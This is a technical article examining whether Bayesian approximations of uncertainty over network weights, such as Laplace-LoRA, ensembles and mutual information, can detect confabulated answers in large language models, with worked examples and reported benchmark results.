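# Can approximate Bayesian uncertainty in network weights detect confabulation in language models?

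## What would uncertainty about the weights reveal about a made-up answer?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, until the output resembles the training text. The trained model can answer many factual questions correctly. When it lacks a fact, however, it often makes up a fluent, specific answer in the same tone as its correct ones, and a reader who does not already know the answer has little chance of telling the two apart.

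One of many proposed methods for detecting made-up answers comes from Bayesian statistics. Training data never fully determine a large network's weights, because many other settings would fit the data about as well. Researchers can try to find several of these settings, ask each resulting version of the model the same question, and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign that the data did not determine the answer. Whether this works depends partly on what counts as a made-up answer, which researchers disagree about.

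### Two incompatible definitions

A model's false statements are usually called hallucinations. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to plausible but false responses that a model states with confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses it more broadly, to also cover output that departs from the user's instructions, ignores a supplied document or contradicts itself.

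Confabulation is simplest to study with factual questions that have one checkable answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. They argue that birthdays follow no pattern that would let a model infer them, so a model that did not learn a birthday in training can only guess. They derive from this that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a model trained only on that data to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays.

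Many authors call such inventions confabulations, but their definitions conflict. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), use the word for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random draws. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant and sometimes a neighboring wrong one. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training text contained a common misconception. A 2024 blog post with the same title from their group, OATML, gives a practical test, which is to ask again with another seed and see whether the answer changes.

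In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. They ask a model each question again with paraphrases, altered instructions and different sampling settings. If any of these changes produces the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, because the model evidently had the knowledge. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty either, they call the error a confabulation. They take this sense from clinical medicine, where the word describes patients who fill gaps in memory with false accounts.

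The two definitions agree on some errors and part ways on others.

| Error | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in some samples, wrong in others | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer each time, never the correct one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer under every seed and phrasing | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

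The choice of definition largely determines which detectors can succeed. If confabulations vary with the seed by definition, a detector can find them by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. Semantic entropy does this by grouping sampled answers that mean the same and computing the entropy over the groups. When the answer never varies, there is no variation to measure, and Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method will not catch consistent mistakes. Under the 2026 definition, a good detector will often need other evidence, such as the model's internal activations or answers from other versions of its weights.

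Kim and colleagues also tested existing detectors against their own categories, using the models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34 percent of confabulations on average. Adding an instruction that invited the model to admit ignorance turned most confabulations into admissions, reducing confabulations from 36 to 4 percent of all errors. The detectors missed half of the few confabulations that remained. Miss rates varied enormously between detectors.

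Neither definition is quite satisfactory. The 2024 definition counts an error as a confabulation only if it shows the symptom that the proposed detector measures. Under the 2026 definition, lucky guesses can pass for knowledge. A model that guesses blindly between two options has a 99.9 percent chance of being right at least once in ten tries, in which case its error is labeled a semantic illusion, whereas thirty blind guesses at a birthday include the right date only about 8 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues do point out that adding more test conditions can only move errors out of the confabulation category.

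It seems better to define confabulation by its cause, as a fluent, specific and false answer that a model produces when it lacks the knowledge, whether or not the answer varies. A stable error is a wrong answer that the model repeats when sampled again. An invented answer that the model repeats is both. A misconception absorbed from the training text is a stable error but not a confabulation, because the model learned it rather than inventing it to fill a gap. Nobody can observe the cause directly, however, and this affects how experimenters score detectors.

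### From one set of weights to many

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into the next-token distribution, a set of probabilities that sum to one. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. A program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Changing the random seed changes the draws but not the weights, so the distribution stays the same.

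The Bayesian approach introduces variation in the weights themselves. Write w for the weights, D for the training data and p(w) for the prior, which states how plausible each setting of the weights was before any data arrived. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over weights:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

A setting of the weights has high posterior probability if it makes the training data likely and was not implausible to begin with. If a fact appears thousands of times in the data, settings that get it wrong fit the data badly and have almost no posterior probability, so models drawn from the posterior should give the same answer. If someone's birthday never appears, settings that favor different dates may fit the data equally well, so the models can give different dates.

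Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network with billions of weights. Laplace approximations, ensembles and their relatives are different ways of obtaining a handful of versions w_1, …, w_M that stand in for draws from it. Any method that does so, and scores an answer by what the versions predict, is a weight-space method. The model's prediction for a question x is then the average over versions:

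p̄(y | x) = (1/M) · [p(y | x, w_1) + … + p(y | x, w_M)]

To turn such predictions into a measure of uncertainty, most authors use Shannon entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero if one answer has all the probability, and it reaches ln K if K answers are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction p̄ is the predictive entropy, and it splits exactly into two parts:

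predictive entropy = average entropy of the individual versions + mutual information

This is an old identity, set out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024): the entropy of any random variable equals its conditional entropy given a second variable plus the mutual information between the two. Here the variables are the answer and the weights. The mutual information measures how far, on average, the predictions of the individual model versions diverge from their mean. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) explains that it is also the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights from learning the true answer. With M equally weighted versions, the mutual information cannot exceed ln M, and with a single version it is always zero, however little the model knows.

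Researchers usually take the average entropy of the versions as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when several answers are truly possible, and no amount of training data removes it. Shorinwa and colleagues give the toss of a fair coin as an example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as knowledge grows. Their example is the seventh decimal digit of the square root of two, which is 5 but which GPT-4o mini gave as 6.

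### Three patterns of answers

A small calculation with three versions of a model shows what the split can distinguish. For now, the calculation treats each answer as a single choice among A, B and C, although real answers are strings of tokens.

| Pattern | Probabilities of A, B, C | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of versions | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared doubt | 0.50, 0.50, 0 in all three versions | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
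| Confident disagreement | 0.98 on A in one version, on B in another, on C in the last; 0.01 on each remaining answer | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Shared error | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 in all three versions, and A is wrong | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

A request such as "name one of Google's two founders" has two correct answers, so shared uncertainty is appropriate. Every version splits its probability evenly between the two names, and all of the predictive entropy, ln 2 or 0.69 nats, comes from uncertainty within the versions.

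When the three versions disagree confidently, each puts probability 0.98 on a different answer and 0.01 on each of the other two. The entropy of each version is then −0.98 ln 0.98 − 2 × 0.01 ln 0.01, or about 0.11 nats. Averaging the versions puts one third on each answer, which gives a predictive entropy of ln 3, about 1.10 nats. The difference of 0.99 nats is the mutual information, which is close to its maximum of 1.10 for three versions. Repeatedly sampling only one version would give the same answer about 98 times in 100, so it would miss the disagreement that varying the weights reveals.

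When all three versions of the model make the same error, they assign the wrong answer the same probabilities that three correct versions would assign the right one, so no function of these probabilities can distinguish the two cases.

The hypothesis is that when a model makes up an answer, the answer appears confident but plausible settings of the weights disagree about it. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) states a version of this, that an answer which appears confident while epistemic uncertainty is high is probably unreliable, and therefore probably a hallucination. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) had already separated epistemic uncertainty from the rest of predictive uncertainty, using deep ensembles, which are groups of networks trained separately on the same task.

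The hypothesis could be wrong even if no version of the model is overconfident. A network that never saw a certain birthday in training may have learned that birthdays fall throughout the year. Every version might then spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Predictive entropy would be very high, at 5.9 nats, and mutual information would be zero. The model would have no information about the date, yet under the usual interpretation all of its uncertainty would be aleatoric. The experiment with Kalai's birthday is weak evidence that something like this happens, since a single model produced three different dates.

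If most confabulations vary from sample to sample within one model, repeated sampling from that model will find them, and the posterior adds only computation. Weight-space methods help to the extent that each version of the model is confident in its made-up answer but different versions make up different answers. How often that happens has to be measured experimentally.

The labels are also in dispute. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that average entropy and mutual information behave inconsistently as measures of the two kinds of uncertainty, and it questions whether the two should add up to a total. The identity between the entropies holds whatever the parts are called, so it is safer to read mutual information as disagreement among the versions and to ask whether that disagreement correlates with error. Farquhar and colleagues avoid the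 issue because they use one set of weights and do not try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Varying a small part of the weights

Much of the work on detection has not used mutual information, for practical reasons. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), the paper that introduced semantic entropy, says that mutual information can be useful but is hard to estimate for very large models. Storing and running even five complete copies of a model with 70 billion weights is expensive, and almost no one can afford to train five from scratch.

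Many weight-space methods therefore vary only a LoRA adapter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way of fine-tuning, that is, of continuing to train a pretrained model on a narrower task. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + (α/r) · B · A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank r is 8, then B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Training adjusts the 65,536 numbers in A and B but not the 16.8 million in W. The constant α sets the size of the correction.

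A posterior over A and B is far more manageable than one over W. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) treats both thin matrices as random, so each draw gives slightly different weights, and takes the spread of the draws as epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) attaches several adapters to one frozen model, treats them as samples from an approximate posterior, and computes the mutual information at every token. In both methods, all versions of the model share the same pretrained weights. Their disagreement can reflect uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning, but it is much less clear that it can reflect uncertainty about facts the model did or did not absorb in pretraining, and most confabulations concern such facts.

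### Ranking answers and calibrating confidence

Researchers in this field most often evaluate a detector's scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a detector uses mutual information as its score, and three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 while two right answers score 0.2 and 0.05. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

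Calibration is a different property, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its observed accuracy. If a model is calibrated, answers given with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If a model states 90 percent confidence for every answer and 70 percent of them are right, its ECE is 0.20.

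A well-calibrated uncertainty score can still fail to detect errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a score that assigns 0.6 to every answer from a model that is right 60 percent of the time. The score is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish correct answers from errors. A poorly calibrated score can also detect errors relatively well. In the benchmark *HalluScan* (2026), a detector with a poor ECE of 0.372 had the second-highest AUROC of six, while the best-calibrated detector, with an ECE of 0.083, came fourth.

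Temperature scaling can improve calibration without making confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax, and the analyst picks the T that gives the best calibration on questions with known answers. A T above 1 flattens the distribution, which reduces overconfidence. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied a variant of this to a model's stated confidence on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The best T was about 48, which narrowed the range of confidences from 0.5–1.0 to 0.50–0.62. The ranking of the answers did not change, and neither did the accuracy gained by refusing the least confident ones. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) found that a higher temperature lowered the ECE of a Gemma model with 31 billion weights on yes-or-no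 questions about causes, but left its AUROC nearly unchanged.

Several papers describe AUROC as strictly invariant under temperature scaling. This is true when confidence is a single number or a choice between two answers, but with three or more answers, scaling can slightly change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose one question has answer probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24, and another has 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The first has the higher top probability, but at T = 2 the top probabilities become 0.42 and 0.47, which reverses the order. These changes add no information about which answers are true, so there is little reason to expect them to help much.

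This matters for judging weight-space methods because averaging over versions lowers confidence by itself. In the example of confident disagreement, it lowers the top probability from 0.98 to 0.33. If confidence drops mainly for wrong answers, both ECE and AUROC improve. If it drops equally for all answers, an overconfident model still becomes better calibrated, but its errors are no easier to find. When a paper reports only a lower ECE, readers can't tell which of these happened. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that simple rescaling with labeled data gave nearly every confidence method it tested a low ECE, including some whose raw scores had been higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

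Test sets record whether an answer is wrong but not why, so every learned misconception that a confabulation detector fails to flag lowers its AUROC. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard their AUROC figures as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations as they define them.

A detector also needs a high AUROC to be of much practical use. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25 percent of its answers wrong and measured how many correct answers it would lose by withholding suspect ones until the error rate fell to 5 percent. At an AUROC of 0.71 the model would have to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers, and at 0.85 still about 28 percent. That share drops below 5 percent only at an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher, whereas the published results they reviewed for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

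## How does a Laplace approximation turn one trained model into many?

A Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. It measures how quickly the fit to the training data worsens as the weights move away from their trained values. Weight settings that fit the data almost as well are treated as plausible versions of the model. The mathematics dates from the 18th century. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) credits David MacKay with the first extensive study of the method in neural networks, in 1992, which found high predictive uncertainty in regions outside the training data. A confabulation detector needs that property, but whether it holds in a large language model depends on the approximations that make the method computationally feasible.

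### From a trained model to a Gaussian

Training usually minimizes a loss of the form

L(w) = −ln p(D | w) − ln p(w)

The first term is small when the model gives the training data a high probability. The second penalizes implausible weights. For a Gaussian prior centered on zero, it equals (λ/2)·‖w‖² plus a constant, which is known as weight decay. Here λ is the prior precision, or one divided by the prior variance of each weight. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to exp(−L(w)), so the weights w* with the lowest loss are also the peak of the posterior.

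Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, give the remaining steps. Close to its minimum, a smooth loss is nearly quadratic:

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ C (w − w*)

Here C is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at w*, which records how steeply the loss rises in each direction. There is no first-order term because the slope is zero at a minimum. Inserting the quadratic into exp(−L(w)) gives a Gaussian distribution with mean w* and covariance C⁻¹:

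p(w | D) ≈ N(w*, C⁻¹)

Suppose a model has a single weight, the log-odds of answering "yes", and after 100 training examples it gives "yes" a probability p of 0.8. Each example adds p(1 − p) = 0.16 to the curvature, for a total of 16. With a prior precision of 1, the posterior variance is 1/(16 + 1) and the standard deviation is 0.24. A second weight that affected no training example would get no curvature from the data and keep the prior's standard deviation of 1. Models drawn from the Gaussian therefore vary most where the data constrained the weights least.

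The Gaussian covers only the region around one minimum, so it gives almost no probability to very different weights, even if they fit the data equally well.

### Shrinking the curvature matrix

In a real network the loss can curve downward in some directions at the trained weights, and inverting C would then produce negative variances. Most implementations avoid this by replacing the data's part of C with the Fisher information matrix:

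F = Σₙ E[ g gᵀ ], with g = ∇ ln p(y | xₙ, w*)

For each training input xₙ, one draws an answer y from the model's own predictions, computes the gradient g of its log-probability with respect to the weights, and multiplies g by itself. The result can never have negative curvature. Adding the prior gives the covariance that most papers use:

S = (F + λI)⁻¹

Examples that the model predicts with near certainty therefore contribute little to F. At p = 0.99 the curvature p(1 − p) is 0.0099, about a sixteenth of its value at p = 0.8. A badly overfitted model so has an F close to zero, and the prior sets most of the width of its posterior.

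The matrix has one row and one column per weight. For 7 billion weights, that makes 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too large to store because it would take almost 200 million terabytes at four bytes each.

That compressed version would fill 49 terabytes, far more than any graphics processor holds. Restricting the method to LoRA adapters shrinks the full matrix, but not enough. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) trained roughly 6 million adapter weights on the 7-billion-weight model Llama 2. A full matrix for those adapter weights has 3.6 × 10¹³ entries, or 144 terabytes at four bytes each.

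The simplest remedy is to keep only the matrix's diagonal, which stores one number per weight but treats the weights as independent. Another is to apply the method only to the last layer and leave the other weights at their trained values. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls last-layer versions the most practical.

Kronecker factoring, or KFAC, keeps some correlations while using moderate memory and compute. In a linear layer, the gradient for one token is the outer product of the layer's input a and the gradient b of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output. The token's contribution to F is therefore (a aᵀ) ⊗ (b bᵀ), where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. KFAC averages a aᵀ and b bᵀ separately over the data and stores only those two averages. Their Kronecker product approximates the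 average of the per-token products. KFAC also ignores all correlations between layers.

The thin adapter matrix A maps 4,096 input dimensions to 8 output dimensions, so it has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 weights.

| What one stores for A | Numbers | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Full curvature block | 32,768² ≈ 1.07 billion | 4.3 GB |
| Two Kronecker factors | 4,096² + 8² ≈ 16.8 million | 67 MB |
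| Kronecker factors, the large one at rank 10 | 4,096 × 10 + 8² = 41,024 | 0.16 MB |
| Diagonal only | 32,768 | 0.13 MB |

The large Kronecker factor is as big as the frozen weight matrix that LoRA avoids training. Yang and colleagues therefore keep only a low-rank version of it, which they update one vector at a time so they never have to store the full factor in memory. This takes hardly more memory than the diagonal approximation.

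Deng, Zhou and Zhu (2022) warn in *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* that the diagonal, Kronecker-factored and last-layer shortcuts are all likely to make the results less faithful. In adapters, doubling A and halving B leaves their product unchanged, so the two matrices are strongly correlated. KFAC ignores this correlation by treating them as separate layers, but it still did better than the diagonal version in Yang and colleagues' tests. On the true-or-false task BoolQ, the fine-tuned model alone had an ECE of 0.040. The diagonal version raised it to 0.170, while KFAC lowered it to 0.021. Choosing the prior on held-out data closed much of the gap between the two methods.

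The evidence on last-layer Laplace approximations is mixed. In *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024) had GPT-2 models decide whether to publish user comments, using one set of weights drawn from the posterior for each decision. The last-layer approximation lost the least reward on all four datasets, ahead of a diagonal approximation over all weights. Yang and colleagues, however, found that last-layer Laplace often helped little and that almost all the variation in the logits came from the lower layers. A likely reason for the difference is that Felicioni and colleagues attached a new, untrained output layer, whose weights were highly uncertain.

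### Predicting with a linearized network

The simplest way to use the Gaussian is to draw weights from it, run the network with each draw and average the predictions, but Daxberger and colleagues note that this can perform poorly. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) traces the problem to the curvature matrix. For the usual classification losses, the Fisher matrix equals the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, which gives the curvature of the loss for a simplified network whose outputs depend linearly on the weights. The Gaussian is therefore a posterior for the simplified network. It is wide in directions where the curvature is low, so a draw can land so far from w* that the real network fits the training data badly.

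They recommend predicting with the simplified network too:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*)

Here f(x, w) stands for the logits and J(x) for their derivatives with respect to the weights. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is itself Gaussian, so the logits have the distribution

N( f(x, w*), V(x) ), with V(x) = J(x) S J(x)ᵀ

For a question with four options, V(x) is a 4 × 4 matrix. A program draws many sets of logits from this distribution, applies the softmax to each and averages the results. Each draw represents one version of the model, so the program can compute predictive entropy and mutual information from the draws without running the network again. Yang and colleagues also tried closed-form approximations instead of draws, but these ignore the covariance between logits and were often less accurate.

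Suppose a model answers a true-or-false question and the logit of "true" exceeds that of "false" by 4, which gives "true" a probability of 0.98. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the models, averaging their probabilities still gives 0.98. With a standard deviation of 4, the average falls to about 0.82. It cannot fall below 0.5, because the Gaussian is symmetric around the trained value. The method therefore never changes the answer when there are two options.

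This averaging helps with error detection, as opposed to calibration, only if the logits vary more on questions the model gets wrong than on questions it gets right with equal confidence.

### Setting the width of the prior

With few training examples and millions of adapter weights, the data add almost no curvature in most directions in weight space. The variance in those directions is close to 1/λ, so the choice of λ largely determines how much the versions of the model differ. A very large λ reproduces the trained model, while a very small one makes the versions differ so much that their average carries little information.

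The center of the prior matters less for adapters. Setting the adapter weights to zero leaves the pretrained model unchanged, so a prior centered on zero favors staying close to that model. Felicioni and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights and got the same effect by centering the prior on the pretrained values.

A standard way to choose λ is to maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. The Laplace approximation provides a formula for it:

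ln p(D | λ) ≈ ln p(D | w*) − (λ/2)‖w*‖² − ½ Σᵢ ln(1 + hᵢ/λ)

The hᵢ are the eigenvalues of F, which measure the curvature contributed by the data along each of F's principal directions. If λ is large, the second term penalizes trained weights far from zero. If λ is small, the third term grows, because the prior spreads its probability over many settings that are inconsistent with the data. Yang and colleagues find the λ that best balances these two terms with 100 gradient steps after fine-tuning. This needs no held-out data, which is valuable when there are few examples. The alternative is to set some examples aside and pick the λ that gives their correct answers the highest probability.

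### Laplace-LoRA on multiple-choice questions

Yang and colleagues combined these pieces into Laplace-LoRA, which they describe as the first Bayesian method designed specifically for LoRA weights. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on six tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples each. In two of the tasks, which are different sizes of Winogrande, the model chooses which of two options completes a sentence. ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA contain four-option science questions, and BoolQ contains true-or-false questions about a passage. The model answered with a single token, such as "B" or "True".

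They compared the method with the fine-tuned model alone, Monte Carlo dropout (ten runs that each switch off random parts of the adapters), an average over the last three checkpoints of one training run, and an ensemble of three separately trained adapters. They reported accuracy, ECE and negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The table gives their results after 5,000 training steps, with λ chosen by marginal likelihood.

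| Task | Accuracy, fine-tuned → Laplace | ECE, fine-tuned | ECE, ensemble of three | ECE, last-layer Laplace | ECE, Laplace on all adapters | NLL, fine-tuned → Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 67.4% → 67.3% | 0.312 | 0.247 | 0.228 | 0.021 | 3.15 → 0.60 |
| Winogrande-medium | 73.4% → 73.4% | 0.230 | 0.179 | 0.226 | 0.074 | 1.51 → 0.63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.3% → 65.3% | 0.310 | 0.219 | 0.182 | 0.074 | 3.28 → 0.88 |
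| ARC-Easy | 84.7% → 85.1% | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.116 | 0.054 | 1.26 → 0.49 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.7% → 78.9% | 0.161 | 0.133 | 0.158 | 0.064 | 0.99 → 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 86.1% → 86.1% | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.35 → 0.34 |

Laplace-LoRA hardly changed accuracy but made calibration much better. On Winogrande-small, the fine-tuned model was so overconfident that its NLL was 3.15, far worse than the 0.69 from giving both options equal probability. Laplace-LoRA reduced the NLL to 0.60. BoolQ was the only dataset on which another method, averaging over checkpoints, did better, with an ECE of 0.012.

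Temperature scaling, which Yang and colleagues could fit when they held out a fifth of the training data, provides much of this gain with less computation. Its NLL came within 0.01 to 0.05 of Laplace-LoRA's on every task, and its ECE on ARC-Challenge was better (0.046 against 0.075). The improvement from Laplace-LoRA also did not hold for every model. On Mistral 7B, it raised the ECE on ARC-Easy from 0.085 to 0.216.

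The derivation assumes that w* is the peak of the posterior, but Yang and colleagues fine-tuned without weight decay, took the weights from partway through training, and introduced the prior only after training. Their w* therefore need not be an exact peak of the posterior or the likelihood.

The tests on unfamiliar subjects are more relevant to confabulation because the model often lacks the knowledge they require. Yang and colleagues took the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested it on the two ARC sets and on four subject areas from MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options.

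| Test set | Accuracy, fine-tuned → Laplace | ECE, fine-tuned → Laplace | NLL, fine-tuned → Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9% → 69.2% | 0.222 → 0.088 | 1.30 → 0.90 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7% → 78.5% | 0.158 → 0.062 | 1.04 → 0.70 |
| Computer science | 42.0% → 45.1% | 0.342 → 0.158 | 1.90 → 1.35 |
| Engineering | 41.2% → 39.1% | 0.384 → 0.255 | 2.19 → 1.58 |
| Law | 37.4% → 37.3% | 0.352 → 0.247 | 2.12 → 1.74 |
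| Health | 48.3% → 49.1% | 0.342 → 0.179 | 2.09 → 1.50 |

Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE and NLL on all six sets. But in engineering, law and health, where the model was least accurate, it remained so overconfident that its NLL was worse than the 1.39 it would get by giving all four options equal probability.

All of these figures measure calibration on single answer tokens, with the correct answer always among the options. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the method detects invented text. They also did not report AUROC for detecting wrong answers, which other researchers measured later.

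More recent tests by Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) are less favorable. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* compares Bayesian adapter methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They argue that the original tasks have become poor tests, since fine-tuning now raises accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2 to 91.8 percent. They found Laplace-LoRA inconsistent across datasets and limited by memory use that grows steeply with model size. On Winogrande, the Bayesian methods were better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning when training data were scarce, but this advantage disappeared as the training set grew. They suggest that anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier collect validation data and fit a temperature.

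### Choosing the prior before fine-tuning

Marginal likelihood can also choose a very bad prior. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) tested it on RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, using three sentiment tasks and the news-topic task AG News. After fine-tuning on 64 labeled news articles, the model was 86 percent accurate. Averaging over a Laplace posterior with λ set by marginal likelihood reduced its accuracy to 40 percent.

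Their alternative estimates λ from the pretrained model's errors, before any fine-tuning. If the model makes related errors on similar examples, a single change to the weights could correct many of them at once, which suggests that a large change is plausible. If the errors are unrelated, they look like noise, and the prior should keep the adapters small.

For a yes-or-no task, let eₙ be the label of example n (1 or 0) minus the pretrained model's probability of "yes", and let gₙ be the gradient of that probability with respect to the weights that the adapter will change. If the prior gives each entry of the weight change a variance v, the expected product of two errors eₙ and eₘ is approximately v·⟨gₙ, gₘ⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Label noise drops out because it is independent between examples. Least squares over all pairs with n ≠ m then gives

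v = Σ eₙ eₘ ⟨gₙ, gₘ⟩ / Σ ⟨gₙ, gₘ⟩²

and the prior precision follows as λ = α/√(v·r), where r is the adapter's rank and α its scaling constant. If v comes out negative or zero, the method sets λ to its maximum. The calculation takes at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning.

With this prior, the Laplace approximation had a lower NLL than the fine-tuned model in all 46 runs. It also had a lower NLL than marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples, but with 4,096 examples, marginal likelihood was better on two of the four tasks. Temperature scaling again accounts for much of the benefit. On AG News with 1,024 examples, the NLL was 0.747 for the fine-tuned model and 0.395 for the Laplace approximation with this prior, but fitting a temperature to each reduced these to 0.314 and 0.307.

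The estimate also becomes less reliable at high ranks. In the formula, λ is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, but the best λ on held-out data was almost inversely proportional to the rank. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues attribute this difference to linearized prediction, whose variance depends on λ differently than the prior variance does. At rank 64 on AG News, the λ from their formula gave an NLL of 0.486, compared with 0.300 for the best λ.

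They also used mutual information to flag unfamiliar inputs, which were texts from another task mixed in with each task's test examples. For the three sentiment tasks, where the unfamiliar texts were news articles, the average AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.81, depending on training set size. For AG News, where the unfamiliar texts were film reviews, it ranged from 0.83 to 0.90. Marginal likelihood did worse than chance on AG News with 64 training examples, at 0.36, but reached 0.95 with 4,096.

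This is the kind of uncertainty outside the training data that MacKay had observed, but here it is relative to the fine-tuning data. A film review is unusual for a model fine-tuned on news, even though pretraining made the model familiar with both. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues did not include the fine-tuned model without a posterior in this comparison, so it is unclear whether the entropy of its ordinary predictions would have done as well. They also leave text generation to future work. Detecting confabulation is a different problem, because a question the model can answer and one it cannot may look almost the same.

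## How do ensembles, variational training and dropout approximate the same distribution?

A Laplace approximation calculates the spread of plausible weights from the curvature of the loss after training. Other weight-space methods don't use this curvature. Ensembles train several models, variational methods learn the spread during training, and dropout switches off random parts of one network. SWAG records the path the weights take during training, and Training-Free Bayesianization adds as much noise as it can to a trained model while keeping its performance acceptable. In principle, all five are meant to approximate the posterior over weights, but each gets the amount of variation from a different source.

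These differences are easy to calculate in the one-weight model from the Laplace derivation. The weight's posterior standard deviation was 0.24 with 100 training examples and would be 0.025 with 10,000, because more data narrow the range of plausible values.

### Several independent fits

In a deep ensemble, each network trains on the same data with its own random seed. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples, so the networks can end up at different minima of the loss.

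For language models, researchers usually build an ensemble by training several LoRA adapters on one frozen model. Papers from 2023 and 2024, such as *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, established this method, which now mostly serves as a baseline. In each adapter, the matrix A starts random and the matrix B starts at zero, so every member begins as the pretrained model and the members diverge only during fine-tuning. For a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, one adapter has 3.8 million weights, while three have 11.3 million in total and take three times as long to train.

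Whether ensembles count as Bayesian is debatable. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski and colleagues state that ensembles sample from the true posterior in principle. But training looks for a minimum of the loss, which is a peak of the posterior and not a random draw from it. The one-weight model has only one minimum, so every ensemble member would end up with the same weight, and the members would agree even with very few examples.

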